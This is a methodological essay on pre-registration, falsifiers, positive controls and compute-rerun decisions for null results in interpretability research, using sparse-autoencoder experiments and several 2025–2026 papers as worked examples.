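How binding a pre-registration is depends on who keeps the record. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" means that a prediction and its criteria were saved to a local file before data collection, along with the time and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. One prediction was 0.435 ± 0.03, a range narrow enough for the data to contradict. But authors control the clocks on their own computers, so a public registry is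 stronger evidence of timing. Neither kind of record shows whether the authors registered other experiments and left them out of the paper.

Plans also change, and *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four studies of a specialised language model, registered a strict rule that any recorded deviation makes every claim "descriptive only". It applied this rule to its fourth study. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) instead labels the individual choice. It set its equivalence margin of five percentage points after the estimate was known, and tells readers to treat the margin as a convention.

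### Claims that no finite experiment can refute

Suppose a researcher predicts that language models represent legal citations at some scale. A search that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion, and one that fails in a small network might succeed in a larger one. No finite series of failures contradicts the prediction, because a larger experiment is always possible. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of empirical science, held that unrestricted existence claims like this one are unfalsifiable because nobody can search everywhere.

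One adequate experiment could refute a restricted claim such as "An SAE trained on 100 million tokens will detect legal citations in networks of 70 million parameters." The drawback is that the claim is now about detection, not existence. If it fails, the researcher can still believe the unrestricted version, but can no longer say the experiment tested it.

By contrast, nobody can prove the claim that no network of any size represents a feature, but a single detection refutes it, even in a very small experiment. In 2026, an independent researcher tested the hypothesis that a network's activations contain a feature exactly when the network needs that feature to predict the next token. The study covered seven kinds of data, with networks of 0.27 to 13 million parameters, and the researcher published predictions for two of the seven before training the networks.

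The first network learned to continue paths through mazes. Choosing the next step requires the current position and the goal but not the starting cell, so the researcher predicted that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. The difference was 0.15. The second network read logs of requests to a web server, and the researcher predicted that it would not keep a running count of large responses. The threshold was again 0.10, and the difference was 0.29. It was still 0.22 after the researcher controlled for position in the session, a check added afterwards because counts rise during a session.

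A larger network might represent more features, but these networks already represented ones they should lack under the hypothesis, so their size does not explain the failures. The same study predicted that the maze network would represent distance, but the probe did not find it. That result is much weaker evidence, because the network had about 2 million parameters and 1.5 million training tokens, and a larger one might have learned to represent distance.

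### Why a failed prediction doesn't identify the mistake

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and the conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is false. In the search for legal citations, the predicted score follows only if the network represents citations, 100 million tokens are enough to train the SAE, the dictionary has room for a latent, and the labels mark the right passages. A low score shows only that at least one of these four conditions does not hold.

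A positive control with planted directions gives separate evidence on the assumptions about the tokens and the dictionary, but not on the one about the labels. It can therefore reduce the number of assumptions that could explain a negative result, though it doesn't eliminate Duhem's problem.

Popper accepted that scientists can always rescue a theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption, but he proposed the rule that they should do so only when this makes the theory more testable. "The budget was too small" meets this rule only if it comes with a new prediction, for example that the score will clear the threshold at a billion tokens.

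The maze study shows the value and the limits of such a rescue. After the first failure, the researcher proposed that attention copies features of early tokens forward whether or not the network needs them. If so, the second network should retain the size of the first request in a session, and it did, with a difference of 0.17 over the untrained network. The researcher counts both results as successes for the idea, but the maze result suggested it, so only the second result was a test. The rest of the revised hypothesis failed with the running count.

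### Three verdicts instead of two

A rule that allows only "supported" and "falsified" forces a researcher to call a broken experiment one or the other. Let Δ be the smallest effect of interest, and let *L* and *U* be the lower and upper ends of the 95% confidence interval for the measured effect. A rule with three verdicts is:

- **Supported** if *L* is above Δ.
- **Falsified within the stated range** if *U* is below Δ and the positive control passed.
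- **Inconclusive** otherwise, either because the interval includes Δ or because *U* is below Δ but the control failed.

Only falsification requires the control, because the control guards against missing something real. A positive finding instead needs a baseline, such as an untrained network, to guard against reporting something that isn't there.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies the rules that language models keep or lose during pretraining, uses a similar system. It marks each registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never later changes an unscoreable prediction to a pass or a failure. Two of the seven applicable falsifiers were triggered. A third, about timing, was not, but the check on its instrument had passed in only one of three training runs. The paper warns that this result rests on weaker evidence than the others. A table with only two outcomes would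 have made it look as if the hypothesis had passed this test.

*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), on detecting errors in matrix multiplication, describes one prediction as "falsified at its precondition" because the test software turned out to be unable to test it. The paper was right to keep the prediction in the record, but by the rule above it should have called the result inconclusive.

### A complete registration

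The hypothetical registration below applies the rule to legal citations. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tokens inside citations and the accuracy on all other tokens, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Studied models | 20 networks of 70 million parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens from a different random seed |
| Instrument | An SAE with 16,000 latents on the activations of layer 3 |
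| Effect | Balanced accuracy of the best latent, chosen on separate text, minus the same figure for an untrained copy of the network |
| Evaluation | 10 million held-out tokens |
| Smallest effect of interest | 0.10 |
| Budget ladder | 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens to train the SAE, with all three runs completed whatever the first one shows |
| Positive control | At least 90 of 100 planted directions recovered |
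| Supported | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0.10 at 100 million tokens |
| Falsified in range | Upper end of the 95% interval below 0.10 at 100 million tokens, and control passed |
| Ceiling | One further run at 1 billion tokens; the authors abandon the hypothesis if that run does not support it |

The control needs the most care. The researcher plants each direction as often as citations occur and in runs of similar length. The researcher sets each direction's strength so that a latent pointing exactly along it would gain 0.10, the smallest effect of interest, then trains a new SAE and analyzes each planted direction the same way as the real concept. A direction counts as recovered if its 95% interval lies above zero and extends to at least 0.10. All 100 directions can share the same activations, so the control takes one additional SAE per network at each budget.

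The second half of that criterion is easy to leave out. Suppose the gains have a standard deviation of 0.10 across networks, so the interval for 20 networks extends 0.044 on either side of the average. If a poorly trained SAE captures only half of a true effect of 0.10, the average gain will be around 0.05. The upper end of the interval will then fall below 0.10 about 60% of the time, so the rule will reject a real effect. A control that checks only whether the planted gain is above zero could still pass.

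The bar of 90 out of 100 is also reasonably strict. A pipeline that recovers 80% of such directions in the long run would have about a 0.6% chance of passing, if the recoveries are independent.

Here are three invented outcomes.

| Outcome | Average gain at 1M, 10M, 100M | Controls recovered at 1M, 10M, 100M | 95% interval at 100M | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 41, 78, 96 | −0.024 to 0.064 | Falsified in range |
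| B | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 30, 52, 71 | −0.024 to 0.064 | Inconclusive |
| C | 0.04, 0.11, 0.17 | 41, 78, 96 | 0.126 to 0.214 | Supported |

Outcomes A and B have identical scores for the real concept. In A, the experiment recovered nearly all the planted directions, so the researcher can conclude that this kind of SAE, trained on 100 million tokens, does not detect citations by the registered margin in networks of this kind. In B, it missed 29 of the 100 planted directions, so the low score is inconclusive. The researcher may then train on a billion tokens. If the control passes and the upper end of the interval is still below 0.10, the falsification extends to a billion tokens. If the control fails again, the researcher abandons the hypothesis without concluding that the structure is absent.

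In outcome C, the average gain at 1 million tokens was 0.04, with an interval of −0.004 to 0.084, which lies below 0.10. The control failed at that scale. If it had passed, the rule would have rejected a hypothesis that the larger run supports.

Under this registration, an average of 0.12 at 100 million tokens would have been inconclusive, because its interval of 0.076 to 0.164 is clearly above zero but includes 0.10. A true gain needs to be about 0.16 to have an 80% chance of being declared supported. The only extension the registration permits is training the SAE on more tokens, which won't narrow the interval if the variation comes from differences between networks. A better version would also say when the authors may train more networks, and how many.

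### A missed threshold and a smaller test set

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds that a claim to have explained a network must meet. The main example is a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters. It reads sequences of brackets and outputs the current bracket, how deeply it is nested and whether the sequence is valid so far. One threshold required the average divergence between the correct answers and the network's output probabilities to be below 0.0001. The network missed it, scoring 0.000174, or 1.74 times the limit.

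The original plan called for 10⁸ evaluation samples, and McCann used 10⁷ to save time. This doesn't explain the miss, because the change didn't affect the network's training data, and a smaller test set makes an average less precise without systematically raising it. McCann puts the sampling error at well under 5%, and lowering the score by 5% would still leave it at 1.65 times the threshold. The other four networks in the same group missed by factors of 1.81 to 4.40.

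McCann calls the result a "near-miss" and does not move the threshold. Under the three-verdict rule it is a falsification, and "near-miss" describes only its size. It falsifies a fairly narrow claim. Most of the divergence came from the network dividing its probability between neighbouring depths, and a deliberately damaged copy that could not tell some depths apart scored nearly a thousand times worse. The threshold was therefore sensitive to small imprecision in the output, which may not matter much to whether McCann understands the mechanism.

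Another bar required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of disabling parts of the network. The prediction method in the original plan gave a correlation of −0.22 on the main network. McCann switched to a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by mathematical identity, apart from numerical error, and the correlation became 0.9996. McCann acknowledges that this pass is trivial. The new method may well be better, but the bar no longer tests anything about that network.

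McCann also describes a change to the training penalty as the project's only deviation from the plan, but the paper mentions at least three others: the smaller test set, the new prediction method and a different way of writing the network's specification. Keeping a dated list of deviations would make such undercounting less likely.

### Outcomes worded "not shown"

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a study of automated scores for explanations of SAE latents, Chen (2026) uses registered verdicts and is careful about failure in them. One common set of test examples crops the text so that the latent's strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without reading any explanation, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did read them. Chen had to reconstruct the marks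 from the pipeline's code, so the 0.979 depends on that reconstruction.

A high score is therefore poor evidence for an explanation, but the scores might still rank latents correctly. Chen registered a test of this on 49 latents. The verdict would be "harm" if one scorer's results on the cropped examples correlated more strongly with the cropping than with the same scorer's results on natural text. The correlations were 0.51 with the cropping and 0.73 with natural text, and Chen reported "ranking harm not shown".

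That wording is better than "no harm", because the test had no positive control on real data. On artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, the test first detected harm when the cropping had a weight of 0.6, and detected it reliably only from 0.7. It would probably have missed a ranking distorted by half that much. Chen ran this check after seeing the real result, but the artificial rankings don't depend on the real data, so a researcher could run it before registering.

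A second test checked whether cropping changes which of several explanations scores best for a latent. The registered rule required the best explanation to change for at least 25% of latents, and it changed for 13 of 49 (27%). Chen had also required this disagreement to exceed the disagreement between two halves of the same data, but the halves disagreed just as often. Without this second condition, noise would have counted as a finding. The verdict was again "not shown", with a note that ten passages per latent are too few for the scorer to resolve the ranking.

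The third test is a clear case of Duhem's problem. Chen trained a small scorer on the cropped examples and registered the prediction that it would keep at least half its score when given a blank explanation. It kept 12%, so the prediction failed. But the scorer had never seen a blank explanation in training, so the low score may only reflect the unfamiliar input. When Chen trained the same model with no explanations at all, it reached 83% of the full model's score. The shortcut was therefore available, and the faulty assumption was that a blank explanation is a fair test. Chen kept the registered verdict and reported the second result beside it, so readers can see what failed and why they might not trust the failure.

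### Analysis choices that change the verdict

A falsifier that specifies a threshold and a token budget can still leave the result open if the researcher is free to choose the analysis. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this choice matters when researchers search for the circuit GPT-2 small uses to supply the right name after text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

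Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the way of disabling components, the metric and the random seed, taking every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Fixed code then converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

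Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the circuit. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%, which is still high if a second analyst is supposed to reach the same conclusion. Changing the seed made almost no difference, so someone who repeated one analysis with several seeds would have found the results reassuringly stable. The study covers one model and one task, and it compares descriptions of circuits rather than verdicts about whether a structure exists. Even so, it is a good reason to register the metric and intervention method as well as the budget.

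Registering everything doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, either. Mahale had predicted that the circuits would be as stable as random ones of the same sizes. The prediction failed, but in the pooled data the real circuits appeared less stable than random ones. At fixed size they were more stable, with a disagreement rate of 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits. Very large random circuits had made the random group look more stable in the pooled data, because they touch every component and so always produce the same statement. Mahale reports the registered result and the breakdown together. Mahale also fixed the criteria for a replication on Pythia-160M in advance, but had not yet run it.

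### Telling readers what would have changed the conclusion

Most readers never look up a registration, so the published result should include its falsifier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, requires this. A report meets the minimum if it states which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether the developer registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

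The standard comes from a different field, but the problem is similar. A developer who reports that a model lacks a dangerous capability is reporting a null result, and the model may have failed only because the testers gave it too little time or help. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also ask for the resource limits of each test, such as the maximum number of tokens per answer. The two requirements cover most of what a scale-bounded null result needs, but they leave out a positive control showing that the test would have revealed the capability if the model had it.

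For outcome A above, one sentence would be enough: "A gain reliably above 0.10 would have supported the hypothesis, and the procedure recovered 96 of 100 planted directions of that size." Readers can then see what result would have changed the conclusion and whether the experiment could have produced it.

### Whether a scale clause excuses any failure

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who developed and criticised Popper's ideas, told a story that fits interpretability uncomfortably well. An astronomer finds that a planet strays from the path Newton's theory predicts, and he proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. The largest telescopes can't see the new planet, so he applies for a grant to build a larger one. When the larger telescope doesn't find it either, he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it and asks for a satellite, still without having to give up the theory.

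A researcher can respond to a negative result by saying that the dictionary was too small and a larger one would find the structure. If they add a scale clause to every hypothesis, they appear rigorous because each claim is precise and each failure is honestly reported, yet they may never give up the underlying belief.

Lakatos thought such rescues can be legitimate. Astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846 because they trusted Newton's theory and predicted where an unseen planet must be. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. Lakatos judged the whole series of theories. He called a research programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if its revisions only explain away known results.

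*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is a recent example of a series with repairs. It publishes a "kill ledger" of registered criteria that went against it. Two experiments designed to break its main forecasting rule succeeded, and the paper changed the rule each time. By Lakatos's standard, the ledger is to the paper's credit, but the repairs don't count in its favor until the new rule predicts fresh results. The paper says it scored all its language-model results under the repaired protocol. But some of the failures that prompted the repairs also came from language models, so only results collected after the last repair are a clean test.

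Defenders of the scale clause can reply that the ceiling and the control are fixed beforehand, which is a good answer within a single registration. In the example above, the authors get one extension and must then abandon the hypothesis unless the final run supports it. Rigging the control so that it always fails would not help them, since an inconclusive result at the ceiling has the same consequence as a negative one. The ceiling also sets a limit that Lakatos's account lacks. Paul Feyerabend pointed out that without a time limit, a scientist can defend a degenerating programme forever by saying that it may yet recover.

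The reply has two weaknesses: researchers choose the ceiling themselves, and a ceiling has no effect if nobody can afford to reach it. They should therefore state in the registration who will pay for the largest run, or set the ceiling at a budget they already have. *What Does a Harness Repair?* uses software to pause the experiment when spending reaches its limit of 700 yuan.

The second weakness is more serious, because researchers can abandon one hypothesis and register a close relative with a new ceiling. They could move from layer 3 to layer 4, or from legal citations to legal language. Each registration would be sound, but the series would still protect the underlying idea from refutation, as Lakatos's astronomer does. The best protection is probably to list all earlier registrations in each new one and to say what the new version predicts that the old one did not. Moving to layer 4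 is reasonable if other evidence points there and the researchers also predict, say, that removing the latent will damage the network's handling of citations. The move is much less convincing if layer 4 is just the fourth layer they have tried in a row.

### Falsifiers that could never have passed

Applying a falsifier strictly can also reject a hypothesis for a fault in the experiment, if the budget was too small for even a true hypothesis to succeed. Outcome C at 1 million tokens is an invented example. Carmichael's probes on Qwen 0.5B come close to a real one, since they would have missed a registered threshold of 0.20 at the standard 350 examples per dimension but passed it at 600.

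McCann caught a mistake of this kind. The original plan trained the bracket network with a penalty on large weights, which by McCann's estimate would have kept the average prediction loss at or above about 0.001. The registered bar required a loss of around 0.0001, so no network trained according to the plan could have passed, and the failure would have taught us nothing about the mechanism. McCann replaced the penalty with a gentler one and disclosed the change.

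*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* first tested twelve latents whose labels were based on tokens that appeared only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few to measure the effect of an intervention. The paper acknowledges that every change to its pipeline came after this result was known. The changes were sensible, but the later results are better treated as exploratory until someone repeats them on new data.

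Researchers can find most of these faults before they register anything. They can calculate the best score a correct hypothesis could achieve under the planned training, and count how often the concept occurs in the evaluation text. They can also run the positive control at every budget, because recovering planted directions doesn't reveal whether the real structure is there. In the citation example, a pilot would have shown that only 41 of 100 planted directions were recoverable at 1 million tokens. The researchers could then have kept that budget as the lowest in the ladder without basing the verdict on it.

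## Deciding whether to rerun with more compute

The plan for the legal citation experiment allowed one larger run if the first result was inconclusive. Few null results come with such a plan, so researchers usually have to decide afterwards whether a rerun is worth the compute. They can do this in seven steps, starting with the cheap ones, since any of those may show that the large run is pointless:

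1. Run the original experiment on a positive control. If it reliably recovers planted structure of the size that matters, a larger run of the same kind has little to add.
2. Find out which budget limits detection, by raising one at a time and checking which increase recovers more of the planted structure.
3. Run a cheap ladder on that budget, with at least three widely spaced sizes.
4. Extrapolate the ladder to the largest affordable run.
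5. Compare the expected gain from that run with its cost.
6. Fix the stopping rule, including the significance level, any early looks at the data and the ceiling at which to abandon the hypothesis.
7. Run the experiment and report the result, whatever it is.

Planted structure can reveal a shortage of tokens, latents or evaluation examples, but not whether the studied model is too small or undertrained, because the researcher adds the structure by hand. Testing that explanation requires a ladder of different models or checkpoints. Other null results have causes that more compute can't fix, such as a model that already refuses nearly every prompt.

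### What a detection must be worth

A rerun is worth its cost if

P(present | null) × P(detection in the new run | present, first run missed) × value > cost,

where the value of finding the structure is in the same units as the cost.

Suppose the prior probability that the structure is present is 0.3 and the false-positive rate is 0.05. If a first run with power 0.2 finds nothing, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the structure is present falls to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95), or 0.27. A new run with power 0.9 would then have a 0.24 probability of finding it, so to justify the rerun, the finding must be worth at least 1/0.24, or about 4.2, times the run's cost.

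| Power of first run | Power of new run | Probability of presence after the null | Probability that the new run finds it | Value must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 4.2 times the cost |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 24 times the cost |

These figures assume that the two runs miss structure for unrelated reasons, so they are wrong if both runs share a defect. Suppose that 0.1 of the 0.3 prior belongs to forms that neither run can read, as with the "black" and "white" labels in Othello-GPT. After a null from the strong first run, the probability of presence is 0.15 instead of 0.043, because the null is little evidence against the unreadable forms. The readable forms account for only 0.026 of that 0.15. Multiplying 0.026 by 0.95 shows that a finding must be worth 41 times the cost of a rerun to justify it, whereas using the full 0.15 would give a multiple of only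 7. The shared defect therefore makes a rerun less likely to succeed, but makes it look more worthwhile to a researcher who overlooks the defect.

The rule also doesn't account for false detections. After the strong first run, the new run has a 4.1% chance of a true detection and a 4.8% chance of a false one, so a positive result would more likely be false than true. The researcher would have to confirm it, and the calculation should include the resources needed to do so. After the weak first run, the chances are 24% and 3.7%, so confirmation is less urgent.

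A second null can also be valuable, because after the weak first run it raises the probability of absence from 0.73 to 0.96. For someone who wants to publish a claim of absence, that possible result adds to the value of a rerun and may be enough to justify it even when a detection is unlikely.

### Reading a rising, flat or noisy ladder

The power of the new run is usually the least certain number in the rule. One way to estimate it is with a ladder of runs at increasing scale. Suppose an SAE's average gain over its baseline is 0.01 with 1 million training tokens, 0.03 with 10 million and 0.05 with 100 million, and the smallest gain of interest is 0.10. The gain rises by 0.02 with each tenfold increase in tokens. If that trend continues, it will be 0.07 at 1 billion tokens and won't reach 0.10 until about 32 billion. A rising ladder supports a rerun only if the trend reaches the smallest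 gain of interest within the available compute.

The prediction is also less certain than the measurements. If each average has an independent standard error of σ, the standard error of the fitted line at *x* is

σ√(1/3 + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*),

where *x* is the logarithm of the budget, *x̄* is the average of the three measured values of *x*, and *S* is the sum of their squared distances from *x̄*. With tenfold spacing, this gives 1.5σ one step above the ladder and 2.2σ two steps above it. With 20 networks and a standard deviation of 0.10, σ is 0.022, and the 95% interval at a billion tokens runs from about 0.00 to 0.14. That includes both complete failure and comfortable success. When a ladder is this noisy, it makes more sense to add networks at the existing sizes than to pay for a larger one.

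Scores that stay flat as compute increases are a reason to stop only if the metric could have detected an improvement. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post by chanind-goodfire from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports results for twelve SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with between 32,768 and 524,288 latents and between 114 million and 909 million training tokens. Their average scores on 113 classification tasks differed by at most 0.017, less than the 0.028 difference that the benchmark could reliably detect.

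But the SAEs did differ. On tokens with unusually large activations, which the training data left out, their reconstruction errors were 8 to 5,508 times their errors on ordinary tokens. These errors generally grew with dictionary size and the amount of training data, so larger budgets made the SAEs worse on these tokens while the benchmark stayed flat. All twelve used a low-precision training method that makes such errors larger, so the range is probably not typical.

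A smooth curve fitted to scores below a threshold cannot predict when the rise will start, because nothing in those scores indicates it. Carmichael's scores for Qwen 0.5B have a flat stretch between 150 and 450 examples per dimension. Even a straight line from the lowest score in that stretch to the highest would have predicted only about 0.16 at 1,000 examples per dimension, well below the measured 0.248.

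Irregular curves are common in language models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that performance improved along a smooth, predictable curve as the models' general loss fell on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) they re-examined. On the others, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied noisily or showed no trend. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in one group of models because the group covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend emerged in another group with a wider range.

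### How well small runs predict large ones

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) directly measured how reliable small runs are, although for choosing language models' training data and not for detecting structure inside the models. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. They checked whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. With models of 150 million parameters, which took roughly 2% of the compute of the large ones, it did in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. For the same compute, eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better than ranking the datasets at one size.

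The compute needed depended heavily on the test. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable with 0.001% of the target run's compute. HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, gave no useful ranking until compute passed a threshold. But when Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, rankings on several benchmarks, including HellaSwag, became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. At least part of the threshold therefore seems to come from the metric, so a continuous score is a sensible precaution in any ladder.

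Predicting whether an effect will pass a fixed threshold is probably harder than predicting which of two datasets will perform better, because errors that affect both datasets equally cancel out in the comparison. *Signal and Noise* (2025) hypothesises that small-scale rankings are more likely to reverse when scores are close or evaluations are noisy. Null results tend to have both problems, since their scores are near baseline by definition.

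Small runs can also mislead because they are poorly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no regular curve. With 64 combinations the curve was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The smallest models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one that good about 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger.

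If SAEs and probes behave similarly, a small run that tried only one learning rate may have failed because it was poorly tuned, and its null result is weak evidence about what would happen with more compute. Testing a few more settings at the original size would take much less compute than a larger run.

Even with careful tuning, extrapolation worked for only about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, curves fitted to independent samples diverged, mostly because they gave different estimates of the loss that would remain at infinite scale. In a comparison of two transformer designs, which one appeared better at very large scale depended on whether the two curves were required to share the same remaining loss. Lourie and colleagues therefore consider the curves most reliable near the measured data. They also recommend using a few well-separated sizes rather than many close together. Wider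 spacing reduces the error of predictions from the fitted line. By the formula for that line, a prediction at ten times the largest budget has a standard error of 3.1σ with three budgets in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, compared with 1.5σ for budgets in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100.

### Pausing, resuming and discarding runs

A researcher with several possible explanations for a null result doesn't have to do a full rerun to test each one. In *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, Swersky, Snoek and Adams (2014) devised a way to divide compute among many partly trained models. They designed it to choose training settings such as the learning rate, but the candidates could also be SAEs of different sizes or at different layers.

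The method trains each candidate for a short time and forecasts its final loss from its curve so far and from candidates with similar settings. In practice it considers ten partly trained candidates and three new ones. For each, it simulates what the next stretch of training might show and calculates how much that would reduce uncertainty about which candidate will end up best. It then trains the most informative one a little further, leaves the others frozen, and repeats the calculation. *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) points out that training runs must be able to stop and resume, which saved checkpoints make possible.

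The forecasts assume that the loss decays roughly exponentially towards its final value. A score that stays flat for a long time and then improves breaks this assumption, so the method could freeze a grokking network just before it generalizes.

Freeze-thaw methods also need a rule for when to stop altogether. Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, study a simple one, which is to continue while the expected improvement from the next step exceeds the cost of that step. This can stop too early, because an unprofitable step may make a later one worthwhile. They write the net benefit of a step as

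(expected improvement − cost) + option value,

where the option value is the expected benefit of whatever the step makes possible.

Suppose a small extension of an experiment uses 1 unit of compute and can't detect the structure, but has a 20% chance of showing that the score has started to rise. If the score has risen, a further run using 2 units would have an 80% chance of a finding worth 20 units. Under the simple rule, we would skip the extension because its immediate gain is zero. But its expected net benefit, including the possible further run, is −1 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 20 − 2), or 1.8 units, so it is worth doing.

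Vu and colleagues tested the simple rule on 840 small problems for which they could calculate the best policy exactly. The rule stopped at the right time in 72.5% of them and lost less than the cost of one step in 89.8%. It did worst when the cost per step was low. They also tested a correction that looks two steps ahead, using recorded training curves from three benchmarks at seven costs each. The correction significantly improved results in 2 of the 21 combinations and significantly worsened them in 3. Looking further ahead helps little if the forecasting model is wrong, because the option value is calculated from that model.

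Successive halving, described by Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, makes no forecast. It trains all the candidates equally, discards the worse half, and repeats until one remains, with each round receiving an equal share of the budget. With eight SAE designs and 240 million training tokens, each of the three rounds gets 80 million tokens: 10 million for each of the eight designs, then another 20 million for each of the best four, then another 40 million for each of the best two. The winner trains on 70 million tokens in total, compared with 30 million if all eight had shared the budget equally.

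If nobody knows what budget is enough, the researcher can start small and keep doubling it. As long as each attempt reuses earlier training, the total is at most twice the necessary budget. This guarantee is less useful after a null result, because if the structure is absent, no budget is enough and the doubling never ends.

Successive halving can also discard a candidate that starts slowly. An early comparison of two candidates is certain to be right only when each score differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final scores. Jamieson and Talwalkar note that without knowing how fast the scores converge, one can never rule out a candidate. Likewise, a flat ladder can't rule out a threshold at higher compute unless something else limits where the threshold could be.

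However the winner is chosen, its score is likely to be too high, because luck helped it win. The final test therefore needs evaluation data that wasn't used in the selection.

### The statistical cost of trying again

Each rerun is another chance of a false positive. If the structure is absent, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one. If each test instead reuses all the earlier data and adds a new batch of the same size, the results are correlated and the chance is about 14%.

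Alpha spending prevents this by dividing the 5% among the planned looks at the data. The simplest division tests each of five looks at 1%. More efficient schemes account for the correlation between looks and usually assign little of the 5% to early ones. A common scheme for two equally spaced looks, due to O'Brien and Fleming, requires a *p*-value below about 0.005 halfway through and 0.048 at the end, so an experiment that runs to the end loses very little power. But the researcher has to choose the scheme before the first look. Someone who has already tested at 5% and found nothing has used the full 5%, and an independent second test at 5% raises the overall chance of a false positive to 9.75%.

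Conditional power is the probability that an experiment will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumed true effect. Let *t* be the fraction of the data collected, *z* the current average divided by its standard error, and θ the expected value of that ratio in the full experiment. For a final test with a cut-off of 1.96,

conditional power = Φ[(√*t* · *z* + (1 − *t*)θ − 1.96) / √(1 − *t*)],

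where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose a researcher planned to test 80 networks, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.031 when the standard deviation is 0.10. After 40 networks, the average effect is 0.01. The conditional power is now 44% if the true effect is 0.031, down from 80% at the start, and 7% if the true effect is the 0.01 observed so far.

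A futility rule stops the experiment when conditional power falls below a set level, such as 20%. Here the rule would stop the experiment if it used the observed effect but not if it used the planned one, so the plan must specify which to use. Stopping for futility lowers power but can't increase false positives, because it only ends experiments without a detection.

Stopping an experiment early for futility is also not evidence that the effect is absent. The researcher saved half the compute by stopping after 40 networks, but the result is inconclusive because the 95% interval, from −0.021 to 0.041, still includes the effect of 0.031 that the experiment was meant to detect.

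The formula assumes that later data resemble earlier data. This is reasonable when a researcher adds networks or evaluation examples. It doesn't hold when the rerun trains the instrument on more tokens, because the effect itself may then grow. In that case, a ladder is a better guide.

### E-values and continuing after a null

Researchers who didn't plan in advance when to check their results need a test that stays valid when the decision to continue depends on those results. One option is to use an e-value, a non-negative number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against that hypothesis, and a test at the 5% level rejects it when the e-value is at least 20. A true null hypothesis is rejected at most 5% of the time, because a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 can't reach 20 more often than that.

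Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen explain e-values as bets in *Safe Testing* (2019). A one-dollar ticket pays *E* dollars, and nobody can expect to profit from it if the null hypothesis is true. After the first experiment, the researcher may stake all the winnings on a second, which brings the total to *E*₁ × *E*₂. Under the null hypothesis, the second bet isn't profitable on average either, whatever the first result was. The product is therefore also an e-value, even if the researcher decides whether to run the second experiment after seeing the first result.

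For example, suppose researchers compare a latent with a random control in independently trained networks. Under the null hypothesis, the latent wins half the time. The researchers bet that it wins 80% of the time, so each win multiplies *E* by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each loss multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. These multipliers average to 1 under the null hypothesis.

| Run | Wins | Losses | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
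| First | 8 | 2 | 1.6⁸ × 0.4² = 6.9 |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 1.6⁵ × 0.4 = 4.2 |
| Both | 13 | 3 | 6.9 × 4.2 = 29 |

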